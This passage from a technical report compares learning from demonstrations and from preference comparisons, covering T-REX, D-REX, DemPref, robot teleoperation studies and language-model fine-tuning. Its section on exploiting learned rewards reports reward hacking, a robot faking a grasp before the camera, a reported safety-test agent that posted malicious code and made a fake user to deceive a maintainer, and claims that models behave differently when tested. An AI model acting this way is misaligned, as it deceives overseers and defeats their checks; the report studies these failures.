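A comparison also gives the learner less information than a demonstration can. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats a comparison as a choice between two trajectories and a demonstration as a choice from all possible trajectories. Picking one of two options conveys at most log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If a builder could have produced 1,024 trajectories and reliably picks the best, the choice conveys log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. At one bit each, El Amrani's 400 planned comparisons would carry no more information than 40 such demonstrations.

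Reliability matters because a novice's failed arch, though also one trajectory out of many, mostly conveys the novice's mistakes. Comparisons are also quick. Raters in the experiments of Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds per answer. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) measures feedback in minutes instead of questions, and compares preferences with simpler labels that take less time to give. For the same 20 minutes of human effort, agents that learned from preferences still did considerably better.

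In practice, most answers convey less than one bit, because the program could have guessed them. If it is already 95% sure which attempt the person will prefer, the answer carries only about 0.29 bits on average. Comparing two bridges that both fall at the first block may give it no information. A program can therefore save effort by asking about pairs whose outcome it can't predict. In *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, Bıyık reports that choosing the most informative questions made learning ten times as data-efficient as earlier methods. Even so, Bıyık describes the information in preferences as extremely limited compared with expert demonstrations.

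El Amrani tried a simpler version, in which three reward functions predicted the answer to each possible question and the program asked only the half on which they disagreed most. This helped little and lengthened the run from two and a half days to three and a half. Christiano and colleagues had used the same idea and found that it made performance worse on some tasks.

Two recent studies compared demonstrations and preferences directly. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, measured how many candidate rewards remain possible after different kinds of feedback from a teacher who knows the true reward and never errs. Demonstrations ruled out the most rewards when the teacher gave five pieces of each kind of feedback on a small grid, but preference comparisons ruled out the most when feedback was unlimited.

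This reversal happens because the two kinds of feedback provide different information. In the notation of *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), a demonstration means that the chosen attempt scores at least as high as every other attempt, while a comparison means only that it scores at least as high as one other. A single demonstration therefore rules out many reward functions. But demonstrations show only the best behaviour, so they never reveal which of two bad attempts is worse, whereas enough comparisons can rank all the attempts.

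Larian and colleagues then used 50 versions of each of two tasks, 40 to teach rewards and ten to test them. When the teacher chose feedback at random, comparisons were often uninformative. In a grid with lava, for example, two random attempts rarely differed in how much lava they touched. When a program chose both the versions and the feedback carefully, the learned rewards worked perfectly or almost perfectly on the test versions, whichever kind of feedback it used. For an ideal teacher, choosing the right examples mattered more than choosing between demonstrations and comparisons.

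In *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) trained agents on four simulated tasks, with 16 runs per condition. Demonstrations alone gave the best results on Lunar Lander and on Ant, a four-legged robot. Demonstrations combined with preferences did best on Half Cheetah, a running robot, and a mixture that also included failed demonstrations did best on Cliff Walking, a grid task. Preferences alone did not give the best results on any task.

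The differences were noisy, and the comparison doesn't measure human effort. Brown and colleagues gave the learner just enough of each kind of feedback to do moderately well with that kind alone. Their demonstrations came from agents trained on the true reward, and a program supplied the preferences. Neither study tested the situation El Amrani had in mind, in which a person demonstrates badly but judges well.

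### Ranking only what the learner builds

A rater can't prefer an arch that the agent has never built. Comparisons push the agent towards the best of its current attempts, and it has to find anything better by practice. In El Amrani's run with a program as rater, successful bridges were rare in the early rounds, and the weight on success stayed low until round 10, when it began to rise. The problem would be worse at lower friction, where the widest gaps need a supporting pillar. The agent might never build a pillar by chance, but one demonstration would show it how.

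*Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* (2026) gives some idea of how much demonstrations add. A program generated preferences over a robot's attempts at three standard manipulation tasks: lifting a cube, moving a can and fitting a square nut onto a peg. The table shows success rates before and after training on these preferences, with different numbers of demonstrations added to the robot's own attempts.

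| Training | Cube | Can | Nut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 44% | 43% | 39% |
| Preferences over the robot's own attempts | 33% | 65% | 51% |
| With 40 demonstrations | 95% | 88% | 57% |
| With 120 demonstrations | 97% | 89% | 72% |

Preferences over the robot's own attempts improved performance on two tasks and worsened it on the third. Adding 40 demonstrations improved all three, though only slightly for the nut. The row without added demonstrations still relies on a few, which the program used as a reference when it generated the preferences.

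This objection is weaker when the agent can reach success in small steps that a person recognises. Christiano and colleagues' robot learned to backflip from 900 comparisons and no demonstration, because the rater could recognise each slightly better jump. Arches are harder to learn this way because a nearly finished arch may look no better than one that can't be completed. Practising on narrow gaps is the closest thing to a series of small steps.

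### Exploiting the learned reward

A learned reward is bound to have errors, and training an agent to maximise it makes them matter more. Suppose the reward overrates one structure in a thousand. An agent that builds at random will produce one of these about once in a thousand attempts, but an agent that maximises the reward may find one during training and then build it every time.

El Amrani's useless block on top of a finished span is a small example of a faulty learned reward. The learned reward gave +0.74 for bringing the sides closer, while the hand-tuned reward gave −0.14. By the weights in the table, though, a block that touches one other block and creates no opposing side still earns a net reward of −0.28 under the learned reward, compared with −1.37 under the hand-tuned one. The faulty weight reduced the penalty for a pointless move but didn't remove it. El Amrani's training method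 also rewards agents for varying their actions, so mistakes with small penalties are likely to be common during training. That would explain why this agent succeeded every time when it acted greedily but did much worse when it chose partly at random.

In a more serious case, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training. An agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it kept the same volley going endlessly. The reward function had learned only part of the game from the early clips. Collecting comparisons throughout training fixed this, because the rater could mark down each new way the agent found to exploit the reward function.

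Comparing attempts works only if the rater can tell when an attempt merely looks successful. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. More comparisons from the same camera angle would have strengthened this behaviour. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the image to help raters judge depth.

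Similar concerns now apply to much more capable systems. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work, warned of a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Christiano and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton argued that training on people's ratings gives a model an incentive to score well rather than to help. Christiano gave an example from a safety test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which an agent running Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub. The agent then created a fake user to persuade the human maintainer, who could have stopped it, that the code was acceptable. The example doesn't show that training on human ratings caused this deception.

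In another of the lectures, Christiano said that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants (Gibbs 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). He expects that correcting exploited rewards and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), but he doesn't give any single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligent system under control.

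The bridge-building agent has far fewer ways to mislead anyone, because it can only place blocks and the simulator determines whether they stand. Its rater can misjudge which failed attempt is more promising, but is unlikely to be wrong for long about whether the agent has built a bridge.

### Is copying safer?

Cloning seems to avoid the problem, because a clone is trained to predict what the person would do, not to maximise a score. Its training doesn't reward it for finding a structure that a rater would wrongly approve of. If no demonstrator ever puts a useless block on a finished bridge, a clone is unlikely to do so. Clones usually fail by drifting into unfamiliar states rather than by searching for a flaw in the reward.

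This is an advantage when a competent person can do the task and a hidden error in the reward would be dangerous. But a clone copies the demonstrator's failures, while El Amrani's agent can keep improving as long as its reward favors better behavior. A clone can also do harm by drifting, even though nothing drives it toward harm.

The advantage also doesn't extend to every method that uses demonstrations. IRL normally ends with an agent that maximises the inferred reward, which can be as faulty as one learned from comparisons. For example, the reward inferred from the skilled builder was higher for a collapse than for a seven-block bridge. Larian and colleagues prove that even unlimited feedback from one environment, whether demonstrations or comparisons, can leave the reward ambiguous in another. GAIL, which trains a policy against a discriminator, also maximises a learned score, so its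 policy could exploit the discriminator's mistakes.

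## Learning from flawed demonstrations

Cloning reproduces a demonstrator's failures, and ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can wrongly infer that they were goals. But researchers have built several methods that learn from people who do the task badly, so El Amrani's first premise, that learning from demonstrations requires good ones, does not hold for every method. Each of these methods needs something in place of skilled demonstrations, such as a ranking of the attempts or a group of demonstrators with different faults.

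### Ranking bad attempts

Most IRL methods search for a reward that makes the demonstrator look nearly optimal. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, instead searched for one that explains why some demonstrations are better than others. Their method, T-REX, starts with demonstrations that someone has ranked from worst to best. It trains a neural network to assign a reward to each state so that higher-ranked demonstrations have higher total rewards. An agent then learns to maximise this reward. If the reward keeps rising for behaviour better than the best demonstration, the agent can outperform all of them.

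The loss is the Bradley-Terry loss used for comparisons, but the person does all the ranking before the agent starts to practise. Twelve demonstrations give only 66 pairs, which is very little data for a neural network, so the program cut the demonstrations into short clips. For most of the Atari games, it used 6,000 pairs of clips and labelled the clip from the better demonstration as the better clip. Some of these labels must be wrong, since bad players sometimes play well. To reduce the errors, the program never compared a clip from the worse demonstration with an earlier clip from the better one.

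The demonstrators in the main Atari experiment were partly trained programs, and the researchers ranked the programs' games by true score. The learners' results come from the best of three training runs.

| Game | Best demonstration | Cloning | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 568 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 13 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 8 | 587 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 2,167 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −21 | −2 |
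| Q*bert | 800 | 150 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 0 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 88 | 1,033 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. Cloning did worse than the average demonstration in all eight, although the version tested had to infer the demonstrator's actions from the images. Brown, Goo and colleagues also used recordings of human novices playing five games. T-REX clearly beat the best human recording in three of these, but not in Montezuma's Revenge or Ms Pacman.

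The ranking doesn't have to be perfect. On a simulated hopping robot, T-REX still worked when about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order. When online workers judged the Atari recordings, between 63% and 88% of their answers were correct, depending on the game, and T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games. On simulated robots, it also worked without a human ranking, when the researchers put a learning program's attempts in chronological order. Ranking attempts this way might suit a beginner who improves with practice, as the people rebuilding towers did.

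A learned reward can fit the ranking of the demonstrations and still be wrong about behaviour better than the best one. In Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games without a clear winner. In Hero, the agent never scored a point. Its very high score in Q*bert was partly luck, because the learned reward predicted scores poorly there. The agent scored repeatedly by making an enemy jump off the edge, which no demonstration had shown.

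Failed arches could mislead the learner in a similar way. Suppose a novice's three attempts used two, three and four blocks before they fell, and covered one, two and three units of the gap. If a person ranks the longer attempts higher, a reward of 1 per block fits the ranking as well as a reward of 1 per unit covered, but an agent that maximises the first will pile up blocks anywhere. A fourth attempt, a heap of six blocks that covers one unit, can rule out the per-block reward if the person ranks it below the two-block attempt. Both cover the same distance, so each extra block must lower the score. El Amrani's rater, who tended to prefer elaborate failures, might have ranked the heap higher and taught the agent that extra blocks raise the score.

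### Making the ranking with noise

Three of the same researchers then tried to do without the person's ranking. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, first worked out when a learner is certain to beat its demonstrator. Suppose the learned reward is a weighted sum of features, and the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1. The learner is then certain to do better if

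best possible total − demonstrator's total > d + 2e / (1 − γ).

Here e is the largest error in the learned reward for any state, and d is the largest difference between the learner's and the best policy's discounted totals for any feature. With γ at 0.9, an error of 0.01 adds 0.2 to the right-hand side, and an error of 0.1 adds 2. A bad demonstrator makes the condition easier to meet, because there is more room for improvement. But the reward has to be accurate in every state, including those the demonstrator never reached, such as a standing arch when the demonstrator is a novice whose arches always fall.

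Their method, D-REX, produces its own ranking:

1. Clone the demonstrator.
2. Run the clone several times, replacing a growing share of its actions with random ones.
3. Rank the attempts by how much noise they contain, with the least noisy at the top.
4. Learn a reward from this ranking with T-REX, and train an agent on it.

The researchers tested D-REX on two simulated robots and seven Atari games, again with a partly trained program as the demonstrator. They used one demonstration for each robot and ten for each game. The best of three D-REX runs beat the best demonstration on eight of the nine tasks. On the hopping robot, D-REX scored 2,072 and the best demonstration scored 1,168, though GAIL scored 2,700. The exception was Pong, where D-REX scored −9.5 and the best demonstration scored 14.

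D-REX relies on the clone being much better than random. Suppose an arch takes eight placements, and a random placement is sound a quarter of the time. A clone whose placements are sound 80% of the time makes an average of 3.3 sound placements before its first mistake. That average falls to 1.1 if half its actions are random and to 0.3 if all of them are. More noise produces worse arches, so the ranking is informative even though the clone completes only 17% of its arches.

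If the clone always makes the same mistake with the second block because the novice relied on a joint that slides, only the noisy versions ever get past that block. D-REX ranks those attempts below the clone's collapses because they are noisier. If the clone always drops its first block, noise improves its performance on average, so the ranking is backwards. D-REX can therefore correct careless slips much better than a consistent misjudgement of friction.

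### Working out whose actions to trust

When there are several demonstrators, a program can try to estimate how good each one is. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025) assumes that they all share the same reward r, but that person i acts on a distorted version of it, r + εᵢ, with a reliability βᵢ like the β in Boltzmann rationality. The program looks for the shared reward, distortions and reliabilities that make the recorded actions most probable. Each person affects the estimate of r in proportion to their reliability, so erratic demonstrators count for less.

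In a simulated grid world with five flawed demonstrators at a time, this approach produced policies that scored 30% higher on average than those from maximum-entropy IRL. Beliaev and Pedarsani then combined recordings of a well-trained program playing Space Invaders with recordings of human players. The human recordings alone were nearly useless, giving a score of 123. Adding them to the program's recordings raised the score from 768 to 910, while a standard IRL method gained nothing from them. But the players were good at the game, and their recordings were hard to use mainly because the colours and timing differed, so the result is better evidence about learning from mismatched data than about learning from unskilled players.

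Beliaev and Pedarsani can't guarantee that their method finds the true reward. A shared reward of zero would fit just as well if each person's distortion explained all their behaviour, so the practical version penalises large distortions. The penalty makes sense if people err in different directions. If three builders act as though a finished bridge is worth 2, 3 and 4, the program can settle on about 3. If all three misjudge friction in the same way and their arches keep falling, the program has no basis for treating the collapses as a distortion.

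A program can learn from very bad demonstrators if their faults differ in the right way. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) simulated six demonstrators whose recorded actions came mostly from an early, poor version of a policy, with only 5% to 15% from a well-trained version. The actions aren't labeled as good or bad, so the program trains a network to predict which demonstrator produced each one.

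This works because better demonstrators contribute more of the good actions. Suppose 5% of Anna's actions and 15% of Ben's are good, and both recorded the same number of actions. A good action then comes from Ben 75% of the time (15 out of 20), but a bad one only 47% of the time (85 out of 180). The network's prediction of who acted is therefore also evidence about whether the action was good. The program now has two groups of actions but cannot determine which is the good one, much as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument suggests. An expert resolves this by labelling a few actions, and a single label worked about as well as five.

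An agent then practises, using the estimated quality of its actions as the reward. The table shows its scores on four simulated robots. The last column shows GAIL's scores when it received only the good actions, which no real learner could pick out in advance.

| Robot | Cloning | GAIL, all actions | Estimated quality | GAIL, good actions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,473 | 1,440 | 5,932 | 5,542 |
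| HalfCheetah | 3,754 | 3,163 | 7,335 | 9,194 |
| Swimmer | 28 | 37 | 195 | 244 |
| Walker | 437 | 738 | 2,962 | 3,533 |

These demonstrators are more useful than they sound, because the recordings contained 3,000 state-action pairs from an excellent policy, including states that only a good policy reaches. A novice whose arches always fall would record no such states. The researchers also told the program to treat the top 10% of the actions as good, which was the true share. When they set it to 20% on Ant, the score dropped to 1,757. The method also needs demonstrators of different quality, because if Anna and Ben were equally good, guessing who acted would not help the program judge the action.

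### Taking over when the learner goes wrong

A person who can't do the whole task may still be able to rescue a learner that is about to fail. In *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020), an expert watches the learner drive a car, takes over when it gets into trouble, and hands back control once the car is safe. Unlike in DAgger, the expert acts only when necessary, and the learner also learns from the times when the expert does nothing.

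Their method, Expert Intervention Learning, gives every action a cost and sorts the recordings into three groups:

- If the expert let an action pass, its cost should be below a threshold.
- If it came just before an intervention, its cost should be above the threshold.
- If the expert took it during the rescue, it should cost less than any alternative in that situation.

The learner then always picks the action with the lowest cost. Spencer and colleagues tested this in simulation and on a one-tenth-scale model car. The model car learned to take a sharp right-hand corner without collisions after the expert had supplied 311 actions, about a minute of driving. Cloning still hadn't managed it with 1,680. A version that learned only from the rescues needed fewer expert actions, 223, but it weaved because most of what it had seen was sudden swerving.

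The person still has to notice trouble early enough and know how to get out of it. The second skill is optional in principle, because the theory also covers a person who only presses a stop button. The learner then has to find the right behaviour from knowing only what was acceptable and what was not, and its scoring rule has to be able to distinguish the two.

The timing of interventions also matters. In the real experiment, the program marked the last 15 steps before each intervention as bad. That suits a car that has just started to drift, but it suits an arch less well because the placement that ruined it may have come several blocks earlier. In simulation, Spencer and colleagues also found that an expert who intervened too readily wasted effort, while one who waited too long gave the learner too little information.

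### A rough demonstration followed by questions

A demonstration too poor to define the goal can still narrow down what the goal might be. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) introduced DemPref, a method that first applies Bayesian IRL to the demonstrations. The person then compares attempts, and DemPref updates the probabilities of the candidate rewards after each comparison.

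A bad demonstration slows this process but doesn't necessarily prevent it from working. Suppose a novice likes bridges, but the ones they build collapse, so the program considers it 100 times as likely that they dislike bridges as that they like them. The program then asks the novice to choose between a standing bridge and a collapsed one. Someone who likes bridges would choose the standing bridge nine times in ten, and someone who dislikes them one time in ten, so each choice of the standing bridge changes the odds by a factor of nine. After two such choices, the program still slightly favours the wrong conclusion, but after three, the odds are about seven to one in favour of the right one.

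In simulation, one demonstration and 10 comparisons worked as well as 20 to 35 comparisons alone, depending on the task. But on a reaching task with a robot arm, three demonstrations gave worse results than one, though better than none. Palan and colleagues think the demonstrations on this harder task were of lower quality, so using more of them made the program give more weight to the wrong rewards.

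They then asked 15 people, six with robotics experience, to teach a real arm with seven joints to move its hand close to a target while keeping low and avoiding an obstacle. Each person used two systems. One used ordinary Bayesian IRL with five demonstrations, and the other used one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The researchers had chosen these numbers so that a simulated user would do about equally well with either system.

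Many participants found it difficult to control the arm from a keyboard. When the robot later tried the task in new layouts, significantly more people thought it did better with DemPref than with IRL, and significantly more would choose DemPref again. After training with IRL, the robot often didn't try to reach the target. In several cases the inferred reward put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle, which stood closer to the robot in one of the new layouts. Clumsy control may therefore be only part of the reason for these failures, because all five demonstrations came from a single layout.

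Comparisons also had drawbacks. People didn't rate DemPref as easier to use, and several complained about waiting roughly 45 seconds for each question. One found it hard to tell how the attempts differed, and someone comparing two half-built arches could have the same trouble.

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, improved how the program chooses questions. They proved that showing two identical attempts can fully satisfy the earlier rule, which picks questions whose answers the program can't predict. Their rule subtracts the person's uncertainty about the answer from the program's. If both consider the two answers equally likely, the question provides 1 − 1 = 0 bits of information. If the program is still evenly split but the person would be 95% sure, it provides 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits. The program stops asking when no remaining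 question is worth the effort of answering it.

They also argue that demonstrations should come before comparisons. A demonstration gives the same information whenever the person provides it, because the program has no influence on it. A comparison gives more information if the program can choose it to address what the demonstrations left uncertain. Starting with demonstrations should therefore provide at least as much information as starting with comparisons.

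The argument is convincing for a single question but less so for a series, because the program chooses each question without planning the later ones. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee the best series. They also assume that people demonstrate equally well at any time. A novice who has just watched 15 pairs of arches might build a better one, which would be a reason to ask the questions before the demonstration.

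Whether a learner can do better than a flawed demonstrator depends on how it combines demonstrations with other feedback. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) combined demonstrations with human preferences to train agents to play Atari games. According to Brown, Goo and colleagues, part of that training pushes the agent to value the demonstrator's actions above the alternatives, and the agent often did much worse than the demonstrator despite thousands of preference comparisons. Nair and colleagues avoided this problem in their block-stacking experiment by having the robot copy demonstrated actions selectively.

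### What fallen arches can teach

Suppose a novice has recorded ten attempts at a wide arch and all ten fell. Some of these methods could still use the recordings.

If some attempts got further than others, T-REX could learn to reward progress. It couldn't learn how much to reward a standing bridge, because none of the attempts produced one. A programmer could add that part of the reward by hand, since the simulator already detects when a bridge stands. An agent could also start some of its practice from the recorded half-built arches, as in the method of Swamy and colleagues, though some of these will be impossible to finish.

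Older methods for learning from failed demonstrations need more information. Brown, Goo and colleagues describe one by Grollman and Billard that requires a person to sort the failures into those that went too far and those that didn't go far enough. This would suit throwing a ball better than building an arch, because the right structure doesn't lie halfway between two wrong ones. Another method, by Shiarlis and colleagues, also needs some successful demonstrations, because it infers a reward under which the learner resembles the successes and differs from the failures.

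Weighting demonstrators doesn't help when one person made all ten recordings. Recordings by several novices would be more useful, provided they don't all misjudge friction in the same way. Intervening helps only if the novice can object to a placement before the structure falls, because the simulator can detect a collapse on its own. DemPref requires less work from the novice, who builds only one rough arch and then chooses between finished attempts.

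These methods therefore weaken premise 1, but several rely on premise 3 to do so. Someone has to rank the attempts, notice trouble or answer questions, and a novice who can't judge a half-built arch will do all of these badly. The main exceptions are D-REX, which needs a demonstrator who is already much better than random, and the weighting methods, which need several people with different faults.

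If all ten attempts failed at the first block, the recordings would add almost nothing. The program would have no progress to rank and no half-built arch to practise from, and it could produce the same collapses itself by placing blocks at random. The recordings could even do harm if the program treated them as reliable, because it would then need extra comparisons to get back to where it could have started without them.

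## Demonstrations as the first stage of training for robots and language models

Engineers who train robots and language models now often use demonstrations only to get the learner started. They first train a model to imitate people, then improve it with a reward or with corrections to its own attempts. Demonstrations used this way don't have to be good enough for the finished model to copy. A two-stage method can also use both demonstrations and comparisons, which El Amrani treated as alternatives.

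Demonstrations come first because a learner needs some successes before rewards can improve it. In the earlier example, random building finished a ten-placement bridge about once in a million attempts. A clone whose placements are sound 80% of the time would finish about one in nine. That would be a poor final result, but it would provide successful attempts to reinforce with a reward for standing arches.

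### Collecting demonstrations for robots

Language models could learn from text that people had already written. Potter (2026) notes in *How to Train Your Robot* that GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and that the research group Epoch AI estimated the total stock of good, accessible text at around 300 trillion tokens. There is no comparable stock of robot recordings, so people have to make them.

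People often demonstrate tasks to a robot by teleoperation, while a computer records the robot's movements and what its cameras see. Some of this work takes place in "data collection factories", where rooms full of people do it full-time. The recordings suit the robot because it made the movements itself. But every operator needs a robot, often can't feel what it is touching, and finds the controls clumsy. Potter understands that only a fraction of the recordings are useful for training.

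People can also record themselves with hand-held grippers or head-mounted cameras. This doesn't require a robot, but a program then has to convert the recordings, as in *Hand2Robot*.

### What 12 to 200 demonstrations can teach

In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) tested how much a robot could learn from about an hour of teleoperation. One operator recorded 225 demonstrations, averaging 17 seconds each, in which a cheap robot arm put a green ball in a basket and ignored two red ones. Cowling trained four kinds of policy on subsets of these recordings and tested them on the same ten arrangements of balls, with a limit of 30 seconds per attempt.

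Two of the policies, ACT and Diffusion Policy, had no earlier training in controlling robots. The other two, SmolVLA and π0.5, had already been trained on recordings from other robots. Both are *vision-language-action models*, which take written instructions as well as camera images. The table shows how often each policy succeeded.

| Policy | 12 demonstrations | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
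| ACT | 3% | 28% | 45% | 93% | 88% |
| π0.5 | 40% | 70% | 68% | 75% | 73% |
| SmolVLA | 5% | 10% | 53% | 35% | 38% |
| Diffusion Policy | 0% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 40% |

ACT succeeded in 1 of 40 attempts when trained on 12 demonstrations and in 37 of 40 when trained on 100. With 12 demonstrations, it usually closed its gripper in the wrong place. With 25 or 50, it usually reached the ball but often failed to hold on to it. With 100, it rarely made either mistake. Prior training on data from other robots gave π0.5 a large advantage when demonstrations were scarce, but its success rate levelled off near 70% as more were added. It nearly always reached the ball, so most of its remaining failures came from grasping it badly or knocking it away.

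One of the worst failures came from the operator's habit of waiting, typically for 2.8 seconds, before moving. When Diffusion Policy trained on the full recordings, the arm failed to start in 106 of 110 attempts. After Cowling cut the waiting time from the recordings, it failed to start in only 15 of 150. The table shows the results with the trimmed recordings. ACT and π0.5 always started, even though they trained on the uncut recordings. The quality of a demonstration therefore depends partly on which policy learns from it.

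The robot's success also depends on how engineers adapt the policy. When Cowling adjusted only a small add-on to π0.5, 0.07% of the model's size, the robot succeeded in 4 of 110 attempts. After Cowling retrained the entire part of the model that generates actions, the robot succeeded in 130 of 200. Someone who saw only the first result might have blamed the demonstrations for the failures.

The study covers one easy task and one robot arm, and the differences between ACT and π0.5 at 100 and 200 demonstrations could be due to chance. Cowling also kept the amount of training fixed, so training on 200 demonstrations repeated each image about 17 times less often than training on 12. The flat or falling results at the right of the table might come from too little training rather than from a limit on what policies can learn from demonstrations.

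### Improving after imitation

A robot can collect further experience by attempting the task itself. A clone can learn only from the attempts that succeed, because copying a failure would teach it to fail. Giridhar, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, get around this with a method called Q-Planning, which trains a second network to judge the clone's suggestions:

1. The clone, which no longer changes, suggests 32 or 64 possible action chunks.
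2. The second network estimates the value of each chunk.
3. The robot carries out a weighted average of the suggestions, in which those with higher values count for more.
4. After a batch of attempts, the second network trains on both the successes and the failures.

The reward is 1 for completing the task, discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step, so the second network learns which actions to avoid and favours faster solutions.

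Giridhar and colleagues found no general harm from averaging the suggestions in their tests. On ten long simulated tasks, averaging reached 99% success after repeated practice, while always choosing the highest-valued suggestion levelled off at 95%. Averaging still looks risky in the earlier obstacle example. If going left (−1) has a value of 0.6 and going right (+1) has a value of 0.3, the published settings give them weights of 57% and 43%, and the average is −0.15, which is nearly straight ahead.

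They also tested Q-Planning on a real two-armed robot, starting from 100 demonstrations. After five rounds of 20 attempts, the robot's success rate rose from 40% to 90% at stacking cups and from 25% to 80% at putting a card in a wallet. When the clone instead trained further on its own successful attempts, its success rates reached only 55% and 30%. Nobody corrected the robot, but a person had to mark each attempt as a success or a failure, which is an easy version of the judgement in El Amrani's third premise.

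Q-Planning can only choose from the actions the clone proposes, so it can't help with tasks on which the clone never produces a successful action. If a clone of a novice always relied on the same sliding joint, the second network would learn to predict that the clone's arches fall, but Q-Planning would have no better action to choose.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models*, look for new actions after a failure. Their group, mainly from ETH Zurich and the Technical University of Munich, trained three models on videos of people:

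- a policy that predicts how the wrist and hand will move
- a *dynamics model* that predicts how the scene will change after an action
- a *value model* that estimates how close the scene is to success

When the robot fails, the program searches for a moment when the attempt could still have been saved. It generates possible corrections, predicts the result of each and adds the one with the highest predicted value to the training data. DAgger also collects corrections for the learner's own mistakes, but an expert must supply them.

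This raised the success rate from 40% to 81% across seven real tasks, such as opening a rice cooker and putting socks in a drawer. In a comparison on five tasks, the method succeeded 85% of the time, against 41% for cloning and 76% for the best competing method. Some of the competing methods normally use human corrections, which the researchers left out to make the comparison fair. The method also raised the success rate of π0.5, which had already been fine-tuned on demonstrations, from 63% to 88%.

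A robot can usually try again after dropping a sock, but a fallen arch can't be repaired. The bridge simulator could return to an earlier state, and its exact rules could replace the dynamics model. The value model would be harder to replace because it would have to identify which half-built arches can still be finished, which it couldn't learn from videos of people doing household tasks.

### Demonstrations written by a program

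Several systems from late 2026 need few or no human demonstrations. In *DemoFoundry* (2026), an agent running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reconstructs a scene in simulation from a reference image, then writes a program that performs the task. The agent runs the program, checks whether it completed the task and corrects the code. Because the program looks up where each object is, it can produce new demonstrations when the objects move.

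*SimScale* (2026) reduces one human demonstration to a sequence of key moments. An agent writes a script that follows this sequence and revises it until it works on three sample objects. Other agents then adapt the script to the remaining objects. The system keeps only the attempts that complete the task at a pace similar to the person's, and uses them to generate demonstrations from new starting positions. *DexAgent* (2026) similarly turns one video of a person into many robot demonstrations, which must all pass the same automatic checks.

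These systems mostly remove the problem of operating the interface, since nobody has to steer a robot through every example. They could also avoid pauses and inconsistent movements. They still need a source for the solution, which can be a person who shows it once, an agent that finds it by trial and error, or a planning program. In *DREAM* (2026), a planner generates demonstrations in a reconstruction of the robot's workspace, and a policy learns to imitate them. The policy can then work from camera images without the planner.

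All this works well for the arch, because the simulator can check every bridge that an agent or a search program produces. El Amrani's untrained person would not have to build anything.

Machine-generated demonstrations work less well for tasks without a clear definition of success, because automatic checks need one. An agent could generate thousands of Minecraft houses, but it would need some way to tell which ones fit in with the village, which brings back the problem of writing a reward. *ACE-CaP-0* (2026) keeps people involved. Its agent develops a robot's control program, runs simulations when they are useful and asks for a human demonstration when it needs one.

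### Language models as clones

Language models also start by imitating people. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model. In *supervised fine-tuning*, people write good answers to sample questions, and the model learns to predict each token of those answers. The loss is the same as in behavioural cloning.

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) point out in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the earlier stage of predicting ordinary text is also imitation. Errors can also compound, because the model reads its own earlier tokens when it writes an answer.

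The loss weights every token equally, whatever the consequences of getting it wrong. Suppose a model gives 50% probability to the word "large", which the person wrote, and 50% to "big". Its loss for that token is 0.69. The loss would be the same if the model gave 50% to the correct dose of a drug and 50% to a fatal one. Someone comparing two complete answers would ignore the choice between "large" and "big" but care a great deal about the dose.

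OpenAI used both demonstrations and comparisons to train InstructGPT in 2022. People first wrote answers for the model to imitate, then ranked answers the model had produced, and the rankings supplied the reward for further training. One reason to add comparisons is that ranking can reward an answer that is better than anything the raters would have written themselves.

### Inferring rewards from written answers

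Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) offers a way to get a reward from the written answers alone. The review *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, by Sun and van der Schaar, reflects the recent revival of interest in this. Wulfmeier and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed that one form of IRL differs from cloning by a single extra term. For each token in a demonstration, the loss is

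−log π(a|s) + λ[v(s) + log π(a|s) − γv(s′)]²,

where s′ is the text after the token, and v(s) is the value of the text so far, which the program calculates from the model's own raw scores for the possible next tokens. Apart from scaling, the expression in square brackets is the reward that Cao and colleagues derived from a known policy and a free choice of values. With λ at zero, only cloning is left.

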